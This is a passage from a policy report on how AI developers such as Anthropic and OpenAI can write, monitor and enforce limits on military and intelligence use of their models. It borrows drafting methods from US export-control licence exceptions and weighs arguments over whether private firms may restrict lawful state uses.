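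The government has a serious reason to resist audits, because wartime prompts would reveal what commanders knew and what they were trying to find out. An auditor with a security clearance could reduce that risk by telling the developer only whether the agency had violated the usage policy. The agency could still block the audit by refusing the auditor access.

### Updates and ending the contract

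A developer that controls updates has some leverage because it can withhold its next model, but this control does not reveal misuse. The Pentagon can keep the model it has, which does not change by itself. Bloomberg Government reported that at the D.C. Circuit's May hearing, Judge Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable. Anthropic has grounds for distrust because it cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, and so does the Pentagon, which does not fully understand how Claude works.

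Ending the contract is the last resort, and Anthropic's case suggests that it takes effect slowly. The Pentagon had allowed 180 days for removing Claude, which ran out on 1 September. Ten days later, the department was still moving classified work to other models and expected to finish by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Abiri attributes the military's continued use of Claude in the war with Iran to how deeply the model was built into classified systems.

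In that case the customer wanted to leave. A developer that ended a contract against an agency's wishes could expect at least as much delay, and might not be able to stop the agency from using a model it had already installed.

Standard US procurement contracts also usually require a supplier to keep working while the two sides resolve a dispute. The 2025 AI deals were prototype agreements, which let the parties negotiate different terms, so OpenAI may be able to end its agreement sooner.

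### Can OpenAI verify that its red lines hold?

OpenAI says its set-up lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon does not cross its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. If OpenAI does run the service, it can screen prompts as they arrive and tighten the screening later, which gives it an advantage over Anthropic.

Cloud-only deployment does not by itself let OpenAI see the prompts, because a model can run in the cloud without being on OpenAI's own servers. For example, ChatGPT Gov, OpenAI's earlier product for federal agencies, can run in Microsoft's Azure cloud (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI has not said whether its staff can read the Pentagon's prompts, how long anyone keeps them, or whether an alert on the classified network reaches anyone outside it.

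Suppose OpenAI can read everything, including the army security office's search of purchased phone location records. A classifier could detect that the coordinates are in an American city and flag the query. But it probably could not determine whether the office bought the data or obtained it with a warrant, or whether the phones belong to citizens or foreign students. OpenAI would have to ask the office for those facts, which help determine whether the office has broken the contract. Full access would therefore help OpenAI detect some possible breaches, but would not let it verify on its own that there are none.

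OpenAI would also risk its contract by reporting a breach. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest. She was talking about the risk forecasts that developers must give the Pentagon, but her objection applies equally to reports of breaches.

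OpenAI's arrangement, if it works as described, also gives the company more power over a running model than Anthropic had. In May, the government was still arguing that Anthropic might shut off its model at any time, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). OpenAI would come much closer to having that power, because it would run the service and could change its classifiers at will. The Pentagon may have accepted this because it trusts OpenAI more, or OpenAI's control may be weaker than the company suggests.

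### Does an autonomous weapon need a model on board?

OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which it does not supply. OpenAI can enforce this limit better than its others because it knows whether it has handed over a copy of a model. The argument fits some existing weapons. The Intercept cites an August 2026 New York Times report about fully autonomous drones guided by software running on Nvidia chips.

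But a cloud model could send a drone its targets before take-off, and the drone would then need only simpler software to find them. A cloud model can also be fast enough for some urgent decisions. In Michael's hypersonic missile scenario, commanders have 90 seconds to respond, and a cloud model can often answer a short prompt in a few seconds.

During the war with Iran, US Central Command used Claude inside Palantir's Maven software for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. Making such a system autonomous could be a small step, because the military would have to remove the people who approve strikes but would not have to move the model. OpenAI might not be able to detect that change in a system that used its service, because the prompts could look the same.

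### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft has already had to enforce its terms against a foreign intelligence service. In August 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's eavesdropping unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud in Europe. Microsoft does not allow customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, the company had said that a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

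The report prompted a second review. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements and internal messages, and Smith said they had not looked at the ministry's content. They found evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access, partly because of its customer privacy commitments.

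Microsoft could cut off the services but did not know it had a reason to until journalists told it. It then took about seven weeks to act, and did so without reading any of the recordings. AI developers that sell through commercial clouds may be encouraged by this, since they may get similar figures on how much a customer uses their models. But The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon. The surveillance therefore probably continued after Microsoft ended its part in it.

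### Project Nimbus

Amazon might not have been free to do what Microsoft did. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021, Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including its military. In October 2025 the same three outlets reported, citing leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, that the contract bars both companies from suspending or restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their terms of service.

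Israeli officials reportedly wanted protection in case employees or shareholders pressed the companies to withdraw. A state that moves its records to a foreign company's servers has good reason to want this protection, because losing access in a political dispute could stop its ministries from working. But it may also leave a supplier unable to act when it discovers a breach of its terms.

Google has maintained that its usual terms apply to Nimbus. But The Intercept reported in May 2025 that people inside Google had warned, before the company signed the contract, that it would have very little insight into how Israel used the service.

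According to the leaked documents, Israel also arranged a secret signal. If a foreign court made Google or Amazon hand over Israeli data and keep quiet about it, the company would alert Israel by paying it a sum based on the dialling code of the court's country, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations. If the reporting is right, Israel could find out more about how the companies handled its data than they could about how it used their services.

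Journalists with inside sources exposed both the recordings on Azure and the Nimbus terms, and The Intercept had to sue to get the Pentagon's AI contracts. Discoveries like these are less likely on a classified network. Anyone who leaks secret information risks prison, and when a prime contractor manages the account, the developer may not have useful billing records. A developer that wants a right to be told about breaches there should secure it before delivery, while it can still withhold the model.

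## Can an exception be written as narrowly as an export-control carve-out?

A developer that cannot monitor how its model is used depends heavily on the wording of its exceptions. US export controls are a good source of drafting techniques because officials have spent decades writing general bans on transfers with narrowly defined exceptions.

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. For many destinations, exporters of controlled items need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

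A License Exception is a standing permission that lets exporters proceed without applying and waiting for a licence, as long as the transaction meets the stated conditions. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740*, an exporter that uses an exception certifies that it has met those conditions. A standing exception would answer much of Emil Michael's objection to asking a supplier for permission case by case, because it permits in advance every case that meets its conditions.

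### GOV and ENC, part by part

License Exception GOV is for governments and a few international bodies. The current text of eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* defines "cooperating governments" as those of Singapore, Taiwan, and the countries in Country Group A:1, most of which are US allies. License Exception ENC, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, is for encryption products, which exporters cannot send to foreign governments under GOV.

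| Part | GOV, for foreign governments | ENC |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Any civilian or military agency of a cooperating government; NATO agencies | Most private customers; government agencies, depending on the country and product |
| Item | Any controlled item except those on a list of exclusions, such as encryption, cybersecurity tools and the most sensitive technologies | Encryption products and codebreaking tools, in tiers of sensitivity |
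| End use | Official use within a cooperating country, or military use by its forces | Mostly unrestricted, but exporters may not supply attack or codebreaking tools if they have reason to know that someone will use them on a system without its owner's permission |
| Conditions | For joint programmes with the US government, a contract and written authorisation from the head of the responsible US agency or a delegate | For sensitive products, a technical submission to BIS and often a 30-day wait |
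| Records | The exporter keeps records of each transaction | The same, plus sales reports twice a year for the most sensitive products |
| How it ends | After four years for "temporary" supplies to US aid and arms sales programmes; BIS can revoke the exception without notice | A change to a product's encryption can require a new submission; BIS can revoke the exception without notice |

The written authorisation for joint programmes must list the items, the recipients and any restrictions. A named official therefore takes responsibility for a defined set of goods, which is a useful feature to copy.

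ENC's definitions of items are harder to copy. They can be precise because encryption products have measurable properties. For example, ENC sets stricter rules for some network equipment that encrypts at least 250 megabits per second. An AI model is the same product whether an analyst uses it to translate a letter or to choose a target. An exception for AI therefore has to rely mainly on its definition of the permitted use, which is the hardest part for outsiders to check.

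### How ENC treats government customers

ENC is stricter with foreign governments than with private customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Government end users* divides public bodies into "less sensitive" ones, such as local police, census offices and health regulators, and "more sensitive" ones, such as intelligence agencies, armed forces and national police. Banks, utilities and public hospitals do not count as government end users.

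Once BIS has had 30 days to review a piece of high-capacity encrypted network equipment, an American company can sell it without a licence to a bank or a city police force in a country that is not on ENC's list of favoured countries. The company needs a licence to sell it to that country's national intelligence agency. If the product is a tool for breaking into networks, the company needs a licence to sell it to the city police too.

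In a favoured country, the company could sell either product to the intelligence agency under ENC, unless it had reason to know that the agency would use the product to break into other people's systems. This more generous treatment dates from a rule in the Federal Register (2000), which dropped the distinction between government and private customers for members of the European Union and eight other countries. But ENC does not cover sales of codebreaking tools to any foreign government.

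ENC also applies stricter rules to products customised for a government. AI developers could adopt the same principle. A model trained to refuse less, like Claude Gov, deserves closer review than the commercial version, even if the customer is the same.

ENC's categories are a poor guide to which agencies might abuse a product. They put parliaments and supreme courts in the "more sensitive" group and city police in the "less sensitive" one, although the police are much more likely to spy on residents. The reason for this grouping is probably that strong encryption makes a foreign state's communications harder for American intelligence to read. One of the officials who review the submissions works at Fort Meade, where the National Security Agency is based. A developer could also sort public bodies by function, but it should base the categories on the harm each body could do with a model.

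### A rule that works in reverse

GOV and ENC permit defined cases of what is otherwise banned. The military end-use rule restricts military customers' access to items that an exporter could often ship to a civilian customer without a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* requires an exporter to get a licence for listed items if it knows they are for a military use or user in Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua or Venezuela. BIS refuses these licences by default. For Russia and Belarus, the rule applies to every item covered by the export regulations. Military users include national police, most intelligence agencies and anyone whose work supports a military use. BIS publishes a list of some of them, but exporters have to identify the rest themselves.

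A developer could write its usage policy this way, permitting most work and restricting a few kinds of customer or purpose. The weak point is the requirement that the seller know about the military use. The export regulations count awareness of a high probability of such use as knowledge, so an exporter cannot ignore warning signs. But a developer whose model runs on a classified network may never see any. In that setting, requiring the agency to state its purpose before it gets the model is safer.

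### What end-use checks have found

BIS sends officers abroad to check whether customers are using American goods as they promised. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, but only 54 took place before shipment.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks that BIS had selected over five years on exports to China and Hong Kong. That is about one check for every 14,600 exports, though many of those exports were presumably harmless goods. BIS had left 99 of the checks open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. In 13 cases, staff had not added Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results to an internal watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because BIS's software cannot alert them to overdue checks.

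In another audit, *Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026), the inspector general counted 676 checks over two years. BIS rated 544 favourable and 38 unfavourable, and could not verify the other 94. Staff also chose shipments inconsistently. One specialist looked at transactions 12 months old, while another went back up to five years.

The State Department runs a separate system for arms exports. Just under a third of the cases it closed in the 2025 fiscal year were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

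None of these figures isolates goods shipped under GOV or ENC, so they do not establish how often anyone misuses those exceptions. Officials also target risky shipments, so the failure rates are higher than they would be in a random sample. But the audits are good evidence that a carefully worded rule can still be enforced inconsistently.

Conditions can also weaken after officials agree on them. Agencies that review licence applications told GAO, the audit office of Congress, that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

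### Public law and private contract

The main difference is that a state enforces export exceptions against companies through public law, while a company has to enforce exceptions to its usage policy against a state through a private contract.

Unlike a developer, BIS can stop a shipment in transit, revoke an exception without notice and impose large fines. In July 2025 it announced a $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems for exporting chip-design products to restricted Chinese parties. A developer that caught the Pentagon breaking an exception could complain, sue or try to end the contract.

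Export exceptions are also open to public scrutiny. Anyone can read License Exception GOV, and BIS must now give congressional committees annual reports on its end-use checks, according to Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025). A developer and an agency, by contrast, can keep their whole contract secret.

Export controls also restrict the US government much less than they restrict foreign governments. The GOV exception lets exporters supply US agencies "solely for official use", in effect whenever no other law forbids the export, which is close to an any-lawful-use term. Equipment for secretly intercepting communications is ineligible for almost every exception, but exporters can send it to a US agency under GOV. The Pentagon could fairly cite this as evidence that the state has never used export exceptions to restrict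 its own security agencies. A developer can borrow the drafting methods, but it needs a different argument to justify applying them to its own government.

### A model exception

The draft below is for an agency that wants to use a model to analyse foreign intelligence documents. It has the same parts as an export exception and adds approval, testing, expiry and review.

| Part | Draft clause |
|---|---|
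| Who | The named agency, its staff, and contractors who work in its buildings or under its direct supervision |
| Model | One named version, with the safeguards it had when testing ended |
| Permitted use | Translating, summarising, searching and comparing documents that the agency collected for a foreign intelligence purpose under a named legal authority |
| Excluded uses | Choosing people or places to attack; searching bulk records about residents of the agency's own country, however it obtained them; planning or carrying out access to a computer system without the owner's permission |
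| Conditions | A senior agency lawyer confirms in writing that the legal authority covers each collection programme; an analyst checks the model's output against the source before anyone acts on it |
| Records | The agency logs the user, task, collection programme and model version, keeps the logs for three years, and lets a security-cleared auditor choose which ones to inspect |
| Approval | The developer's heads of safety and policy both sign; sales staff have no vote; the board receives the text |
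| Testing | Before use, the developer and the agency try the model on realistic documents and on requests outside the exception, and record errors and needless refusals |
| Expiry | Twelve months after signing, or sooner if the agency breaks the terms or the legal authority changes; the agency stops any excluded use at once and has six months to replace the model for other work |
| Review | Three months before expiry, the people who signed read the auditor's findings and decide in writing whether to renew the exception |

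Anthropic's 2024 exception for similar work also depended on the agency, the purpose and the model. The limit on contractors comes from GOV, where one provision covers support staff only if they work inside a US government facility or under a government employee's direct supervision. Without that limit, the agency could pass the model to a company the developer had never considered.

The exception lasts much less than the four years GOV allows because developers replace their models so quickly. Six months to move to another model may still be too short, since the Pentagon took longer than the 180 days it had allowed itself to remove Claude. A longer transition period would make expiry a weaker threat, so the draft requires the agency to stop excluded uses immediately.

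An agency would probably object most to the auditor. It could reasonably insist on choosing the auditor from a list of cleared candidates and on having the auditor report only whether the agency had kept to the terms. If the agency refused any outside inspection, the developer would have to trust it to comply. In return for accepting an auditor, the agency would get an arrangement in which its analysts never had to ask the developer to approve a particular document. The developer could also put a summary of the exception in a public register.

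### Three requests

**Translating foreign intercepts.** An analyst asks the model to translate messages between two officers in a foreign army. The exception covers this because the agency intercepted the messages under the named authority. It still applies if one officer mentions an American or writes to one, because nobody can know that before reading the message. It does not allow the analyst to then use the model to search bulk records for that American.

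The case is harder if the translation reveals where the officers will meet. The agency may pass the location to a military command, which may decide to bomb it. The exception forbids using the model to choose the target, but it lets people use an accurate translation to do so. A ban on every translation that might contribute to an attack would rule out most military intelligence work. A developer that cannot accept its model's translations being used this way should not grant the exception.

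An agency might buy phone location records and ask the model which people in the agency's own country have visited a foreign embassy. The search has a foreign intelligence purpose and may be lawful, but the exception excludes bulk records about residents. The word "residents" also covers foreign students and temporary workers, whom the term "U.S. persons" in OpenAI's Pentagon contract generally leaves out. The agency cannot argue that a single search is not "tracking", because the exclusion depends on the kind of data, not on how long the agency watches someone.

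This clear rule also blocks some uses that may be justified. The agency might have found a real spy, or it might obtain a database that a foreign intelligence service had stolen from an American hotel chain and want to know which officials the thieves could identify. The second use would be defensive, but the draft excludes it because the records are about residents. The agency would have to ask for a separate exception, which could cover that one database.

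The agency is planning a cyber operation. It has obtained diagrams of a foreign ministry's network and asks the model which server to break into first. Reading the diagrams is document analysis, but the exception excludes the request because the agency wants help with unauthorised access. ENC's restriction on attack tools also depends on whether the system's owner has given permission.

The agency could get around the exclusion by asking only for a summary of the diagrams and giving it to a hacking team. That prompt would look the same as a request from an analyst studying how the ministry is organised. The log records which user asked and for what task, which might help an auditor, but only if the user described the task honestly. An agency that regularly needs such work should seek a separate exception for it. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations,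 so a developer might well agree.

The draft works best when a restriction depends on something an auditor can check, such as where records came from. It is much less reliable when the same prompt could serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose.

### Which governments should qualify?

The draft leaves the agency's name blank. A developer with customers in many countries needs a way to decide which governments' agencies the exception can cover.

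A country list is the simplest method. Exporters can quickly check whether a government is on GOV's list, and the developer's sales staff cannot change the answer to win a contract.

The objection is that a country list reflects alliances more than conduct, and often changes only after harm has occurred. BIS added Burma to its military end-use countries in response to the coup there, according to *Commerce Department Expands Controls on Military Intelligence End Uses and End Users*. An ally that dismissed its independent judges might stay on the list for years. GOV also covers every agency of a cooperating government, so a listed country's secret police would qualify.

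Politics can quickly change which countries are on a list. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of the most advanced AI models and included an exception for companies based in listed countries. By May the Trump administration had announced that it would not enforce the rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* reports that the administration's AI Action Plan instead offers American AI to all countries "willing to join America's AI alliance". A developer that adopted the US government's list would be adopting its foreign policy, and customers in other countries would notice.

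**A rule-of-law test** is based on how a state controls its agencies. A developer could ask whether an independent judge approves intrusive surveillance, whether legislators can inspect the agency's records, and whether people can challenge the agency in court. The answers bear directly on the risk of abuse, and a new government's behaviour can change them even if its alliances stay the same.

Governments can object that a technology company has no special competence to judge their constitutions. The company also has a financial interest in the result, and may be tempted to approve a large customer and reject a small one. Published criteria and an outside panel would reduce both problems, but the developer would still have to make some contestable judgements, such as how much weight to give a court that meets in secret and hears only the government's side.

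**Equal treatment of all states** avoids these judgements. A developer could grant every government the same exception, or grant none of them one. This would appeal to a company that wants foreign customers to see it as neutral.

But identical terms can have very different effects. One agency might use the draft exception to read a hostile army's messages, while another might use it to read letters from exiled dissidents, which it also regards as foreign intelligence. Refusing every government would prevent the second use, but also the first. An American developer could not treat all states identically anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires it to have a licence to knowingly supply any item covered by the regulations for military intelligence in China or Russia.

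A rule-of-law test seems the best of the three, as long as the developer applies it to a particular agency and use rather than a whole country. The law would still rule out some customers before the developer applied the test. The developer can also borrow from equal treatment by asking every government, including its own, the same questions. The United States might then pass for translating foreign intercepts, which its agencies collect under statutes and some court supervision. It might fail for searching purchased data on residents, which its agencies may be able to do without a warrant.

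## Should private developers limit what a state may lawfully do?

American law lets a developer decline a lawful use, although the developer can lose government work for doing so. People have given four main answers to the question of whether a developer should decline.

### Four positions

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, thinks suppliers should accept any lawful use of their products. He said that anyone who wants a defence company to go beyond what the law and elected leaders require is asking for a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, 2026). The America First Policy Institute's *Big Tech wants the final say in national security. That’s a problem* similarly argues that only people accountable to the public should control military technology.

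Amodei would accept lawful uses except for a few red lines. He supports national defence unless it would make the United States "more like our autocratic adversaries" (quoted in Scientific American). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 27 February that he shared Anthropic's red lines (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*). But the contract OpenAI agreed to that day permits "all lawful purposes" and ties most of its limits to existing rules, so in practice the company's position is somewhere between Luckey's and Amodei's.

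A developer can grant only **narrow exceptions**, keeping its general bans but permitting specific work for specific agencies. Anthropic did this in 2024, when it allowed foreign intelligence analysis but kept its bans on weapons design and malicious hacking. OpenAI's usage policy has also required the company's approval for national security work since October 2025, although its Pentagon contract is much broader.

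No large American developer now refuses all military and intelligence work. OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" came close until January 2024. Google's refusal in 2018 was narrower. So many employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, that Google declined to renew the contract and pledged to keep its AI out of weapons (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*).

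The table applies each position to three tasks, assuming that all three are lawful.

| Position | Translate a foreign army's messages | Fix a howitzer's fire-control software | Search a whole city's purchased location records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any lawful use except a few red lines | Yes | Yes | No, if mass surveillance is a red line |
| Narrow exceptions | Yes, for an approved agency | Only with a separate exception | Only with a separate exception |
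| Refusal | No | No | No |

### Who answers for a war?

Luckey argues from democratic authority that suppliers should leave decisions about how the armed forces fight to the government. He reasons that voters should be able to remove the people who make those decisions. In his view, a supplier that forbids a lawful use is making some of them, and voters cannot remove its executives.

*Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (Wiblin, 2026) discusses Luckey's example of a contract term that forbids targeting innocent civilians. Almost everyone would agree with the term, but somebody has to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. A supplier that can enforce the term gets a say in those decisions, which normally belong to commanders and government lawyers.

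Wiblin, a podcast host, argues that democracy requires elected leaders to decide national security policy but does not require private citizens to supply whatever those leaders want. He rejects the claim that a supplier that sets conditions is deciding how the armed forces fight. Amy Zegart, a Stanford scholar of intelligence, objected that Anthropic's stance gave "one billionaire" an extraordinary say in national defence. The economist David Henderson replied that people who decline to join the army are not elected either (*Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?*).

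This reply is itself an argument for limits. People may generally choose what they sell and on what terms, and no law orders developers to sell AI for every lawful purpose, so a developer may decline. A developer that declines a sale meets Luckey's own standard of obeying the law and elected leaders, unless those leaders have lawfully ordered it to sell. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* adds that if the Pentagon found a law that compelled Anthropic, the company should obey it or openly accept the punishment.

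The comparison with a volunteer army is weaker when there is only one supplier. An army can easily do without one recruit, but in February 2026 Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems. Democracies often limit how freely businesses that everyone depends on, such as electricity companies, can choose their customers. But they usually do so through legislation that applies to the whole industry, and Congress has passed no such law for AI.

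Public opinion is only modest evidence on this question. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which almost twice as many Americans supported letting AI companies set limits on the military as supported letting the military use their products as it likes. This makes it harder to argue that the restrictions go against the public's wishes. But a poll about companies in general doesn't settle who should interpret a disputed clause during a war.

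Abiri, a law professor, accepts much of Luckey's complaint but draws a different conclusion. He argues that the use of AI to choose bombing targets is a matter for legislatures, treaties and the public, and should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". In his view, Anthropic's contract lacked democratic authority, however seriously the company had thought about it. But his argument doesn't support an "any lawful use" standard where the legislature has never considered the use in question. A decision by the defence secretary's lawyers, kept secret from voters, also has limited democratic authority.

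The democratic argument is therefore strong against a developer that wants to approve individual operations or interpret a vague clause for the military, but much weaker against one that states in advance what it will not sell and lets the government buy from someone else.

### Can an army depend on a supplier's consent?

A general in any political system could make the argument from command. Wars produce emergencies that nobody foresaw, and an army must be able to use its tools in them. It cannot count on a tool that a supplier can restrict or withdraw, so it should not rely on tools that come with a supplier's conditions.

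The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI. It cites Ukraine, where systems that autonomously detect and strike targets have reportedly engaged them at three to four times the usual rate, sometimes without meaningful human oversight. The Pentagon expects more such changes and does not want to renegotiate a contract after each one.

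Wei and Shu say that a supplier can constrain an army without meaning to. The possibility of withdrawal gives the supplier bargaining power, and staff who work with one model for long enough start to plan around what that model will do. This argument is conceptual, but the Pentagon's difficulty in replacing Claude is good evidence for its concern about dependence.

Not all writers with military experience share the Pentagon's conclusion. According to O'Brien, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven when Google pulled out, found Anthropic's red lines "reasonable". A veteran writing for Fox News largely agreed with Anthropic's limits, wanting a human being in the kill chain and no expansion of domestic surveillance, but insisted that no company should hold a veto over national defence.

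The usual reply is that the danger comes from having a single supplier. An army that depends on one supplier is vulnerable if that supplier goes bankrupt or its next model performs badly, even if the contract allows any lawful use. Wei and Shu want every model to be replaceable and would have the Pentagon test whether a mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy. *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, from the conservative think tank AEI, similarly argues that removing a supplier's limits does not give the government the capacity it lacks. AEI thinks the state should determine lawful military use but should not retaliate against a company that refuses new terms.

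A clear limit is also easier to plan around than an uncertain one. Officers already plan around trucks that cannot cross deep rivers and missiles that do not work in heavy rain. If Anthropic will not supply a model for fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon can buy something else for that job before a war starts. Planning is much harder when a developer approves uses case by case, or when its policy relies on a term like "mass surveillance" that two lawyers may read differently.

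Being able to switch models would not help the Pentagon if every good supplier refused the same use. It would then have to build its own model, use an inferior one or give up the use. That could be a failure of national defence or a sensible restraint, depending on the use, which the argument from command does not cover. The argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to want several suppliers and precise terms, but a weaker reason for every supplier to accept every lawful use.

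### Did the replacement argument survive 2026?

People who want developers to cooperate often argue that refusal is pointless because if a careful developer turns down a contract, a less careful one will take it. The agency would then do the same things with fewer safeguards, and the careful developer would have lost any influence.

The prediction that somebody else would sign proved largely correct. OpenAI began negotiating only two days before it signed, according to thezvi, and by early May the Pentagon had eight suppliers for its classified networks. Project Maven similarly continued without Google after the company's refusal in 2018, and Palantir's Maven software later included Claude.

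Replacing a model takes longer than signing a contract. According to thezvi, neither OpenAI's nor xAI's models were ready for classified networks in early March. The Pentagon was still moving classified work off Claude in September, so it needed more than six months to replace a supplier it wanted to leave.

The evidence is mixed on whether the replacements were less careful. On autonomous weapons, OpenAI's contract and Google's leaked terms are weaker than Anthropic's were, and xAI has published no limits. But OpenAI's March wording restricts the surveillance of Americans with purchased data. According to thezvi, who relied partly on private sources, the Pentagon insisted in its last talks with Anthropic on being able to analyse such data. If that is right, Anthropic's refusal probably helped OpenAI get a concession that Anthropic could not.

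The argument can also be self-fulfilling, because if every developer believes its rivals will sign, each has a reason to sign first. Employees of OpenAI and Google warned about this before the deadline in an open letter quoted by O'Brien: "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in." A joint refusal would have left the Pentagon with far fewer alternatives. But thezvi reports that OpenAI thought antitrust law prevented it from discussing terms with Anthropic, so even developers with the same red lines may find it hard to defend them together.

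The argument also doesn't settle what a developer should be willing to do itself. A soldier has a good reason to refuse to shoot a prisoner even if the next soldier will obey. This reasoning applies less to a developer that objects to a use because of its consequences, since it should care whether refusing changes them.

The replacement argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic held a veto over the armed forces, because a developer that the Pentagon can replace within days has no veto. Anthropic was only partly replaceable, since its rivals could sign quickly but could not take over its work for months. Those who want developers to allow any lawful use can rely on either argument, but each one weakens the other.

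### Laws that assumed people would do the work

The first major argument for Anthropic's limits is that legislators wrote the surveillance laws when people had to read what an agency collected, which made mass analysis too expensive. AI removes most of that expense. Some uses are therefore lawful only because legislators never expected them, and a developer may reasonably decline those uses until legislators have considered them.

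Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted an expert in national security law, interprets the law as letting an agency analyse data it has bought from a company as it likes, except for certain phone location records that a 2018 Supreme Court ruling protects. An agency that has bought a month of text messages might want to find everyone who sympathises with a dissident. A keyword search would find only the messages that name her, and her supporters can avoid using her name. There would be too many other messages for officials to read, but a language model could read them all, and it could also score every citizen's presumed loyalty.

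O'Brien reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department had no interest in using AI for it. According to the guest post, however, the government reserves terms such as "mass domestic surveillance" for searching its databases in bulk, and uses milder words for building them. Parnell may therefore have been sincere but meant something much narrower than most listeners would assume.

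The best reply is that legislators' silence can be deliberate. Congress knows that agencies buy data, and members of both parties have criticised the practice, yet it remains legal. A developer that fills the gap is guessing what Congress would do, and has no special reason to think it is right. Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, argues that if the public finds a military use of AI unacceptable, it should get new laws passed. He thinks the Pentagon should maximise its fighting ability within the law, and he would not rely on companies' virtue.

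Amodei agrees that Congress should settle the matter but says it "doesn't move fast", according to Compact's *Big Tech's War on Democracy*. Legislation would have more authority than any contract, but a developer has to decide what to sell while Congress deliberates. Refusing delays the agency if Congress later approves the use, but if the developer agrees and Congress later forbids it, the agency may already have profiles of millions of people.

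This supports a temporary limit. If Congress debated the mass analysis of purchased data and expressly authorised it with safeguards, a developer could no longer say the law had failed to keep up. It could still refuse on grounds of conscience, but it would be disagreeing with a decision Congress had made.

### What the maker knows

Amodei's case against fully autonomous weapons relied partly on technical knowledge. A weapon that fails can kill civilians or the army's own soldiers. The developer knows better than its customers how its model fails, so it should be able to withhold the model from uses it knows to be unsafe.

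Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gives this some support from outside the industry. In *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*, Marcus quotes him as calling it "ludicrous" to suggest using any current large language model in a fully autonomous lethal weapon. Shanahan had no evident commercial reason to take Anthropic's side.

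But whether a model is reliable enough to use also depends on the alternative. A model that misidentifies one aircraft in a hundred would be a terrible replacement for a careful crew with ten minutes to decide, but it might be better than an exhausted crew with ten seconds. Anthropic knows its model, but the armed forces know more about how exhausted crews perform.

Military customers sometimes have good reasons to exceed a manufacturer's limits. An engine maker can tell an air force the highest safe temperature for its engine, and a pilot under attack may still decide to exceed it. On this view, a developer has a duty to disclose what it knows about its model's failures, and the commander decides whether to take the risk. The comparison is imperfect because a developer often can't predict when its model will fail, so it can't give a comparable limit. The pilot also mainly risks the aircraft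 and its crew, whereas a faulty autonomous weapon can kill people who never accepted the risk.

A single ban on "fully autonomous weapons" is also rather crude. The Internet Governance Project calls Anthropic's term technically imprecise, and the anonymous writers on Astral Codex Ten, who broadly support the company, accept that full autonomy is already appropriate for some missile defences on navy ships. Those defences target fast metal objects with few civilians nearby, which is much easier than finding gunmen in a city. The argument from technical knowledge therefore fits narrow exceptions better than a general red line, because a developer can test a model for one job but not for every weapon that somebody might build. Narrow exceptions would, however, cause the delay that Michael complained about.

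### When should a reliability limit lapse?

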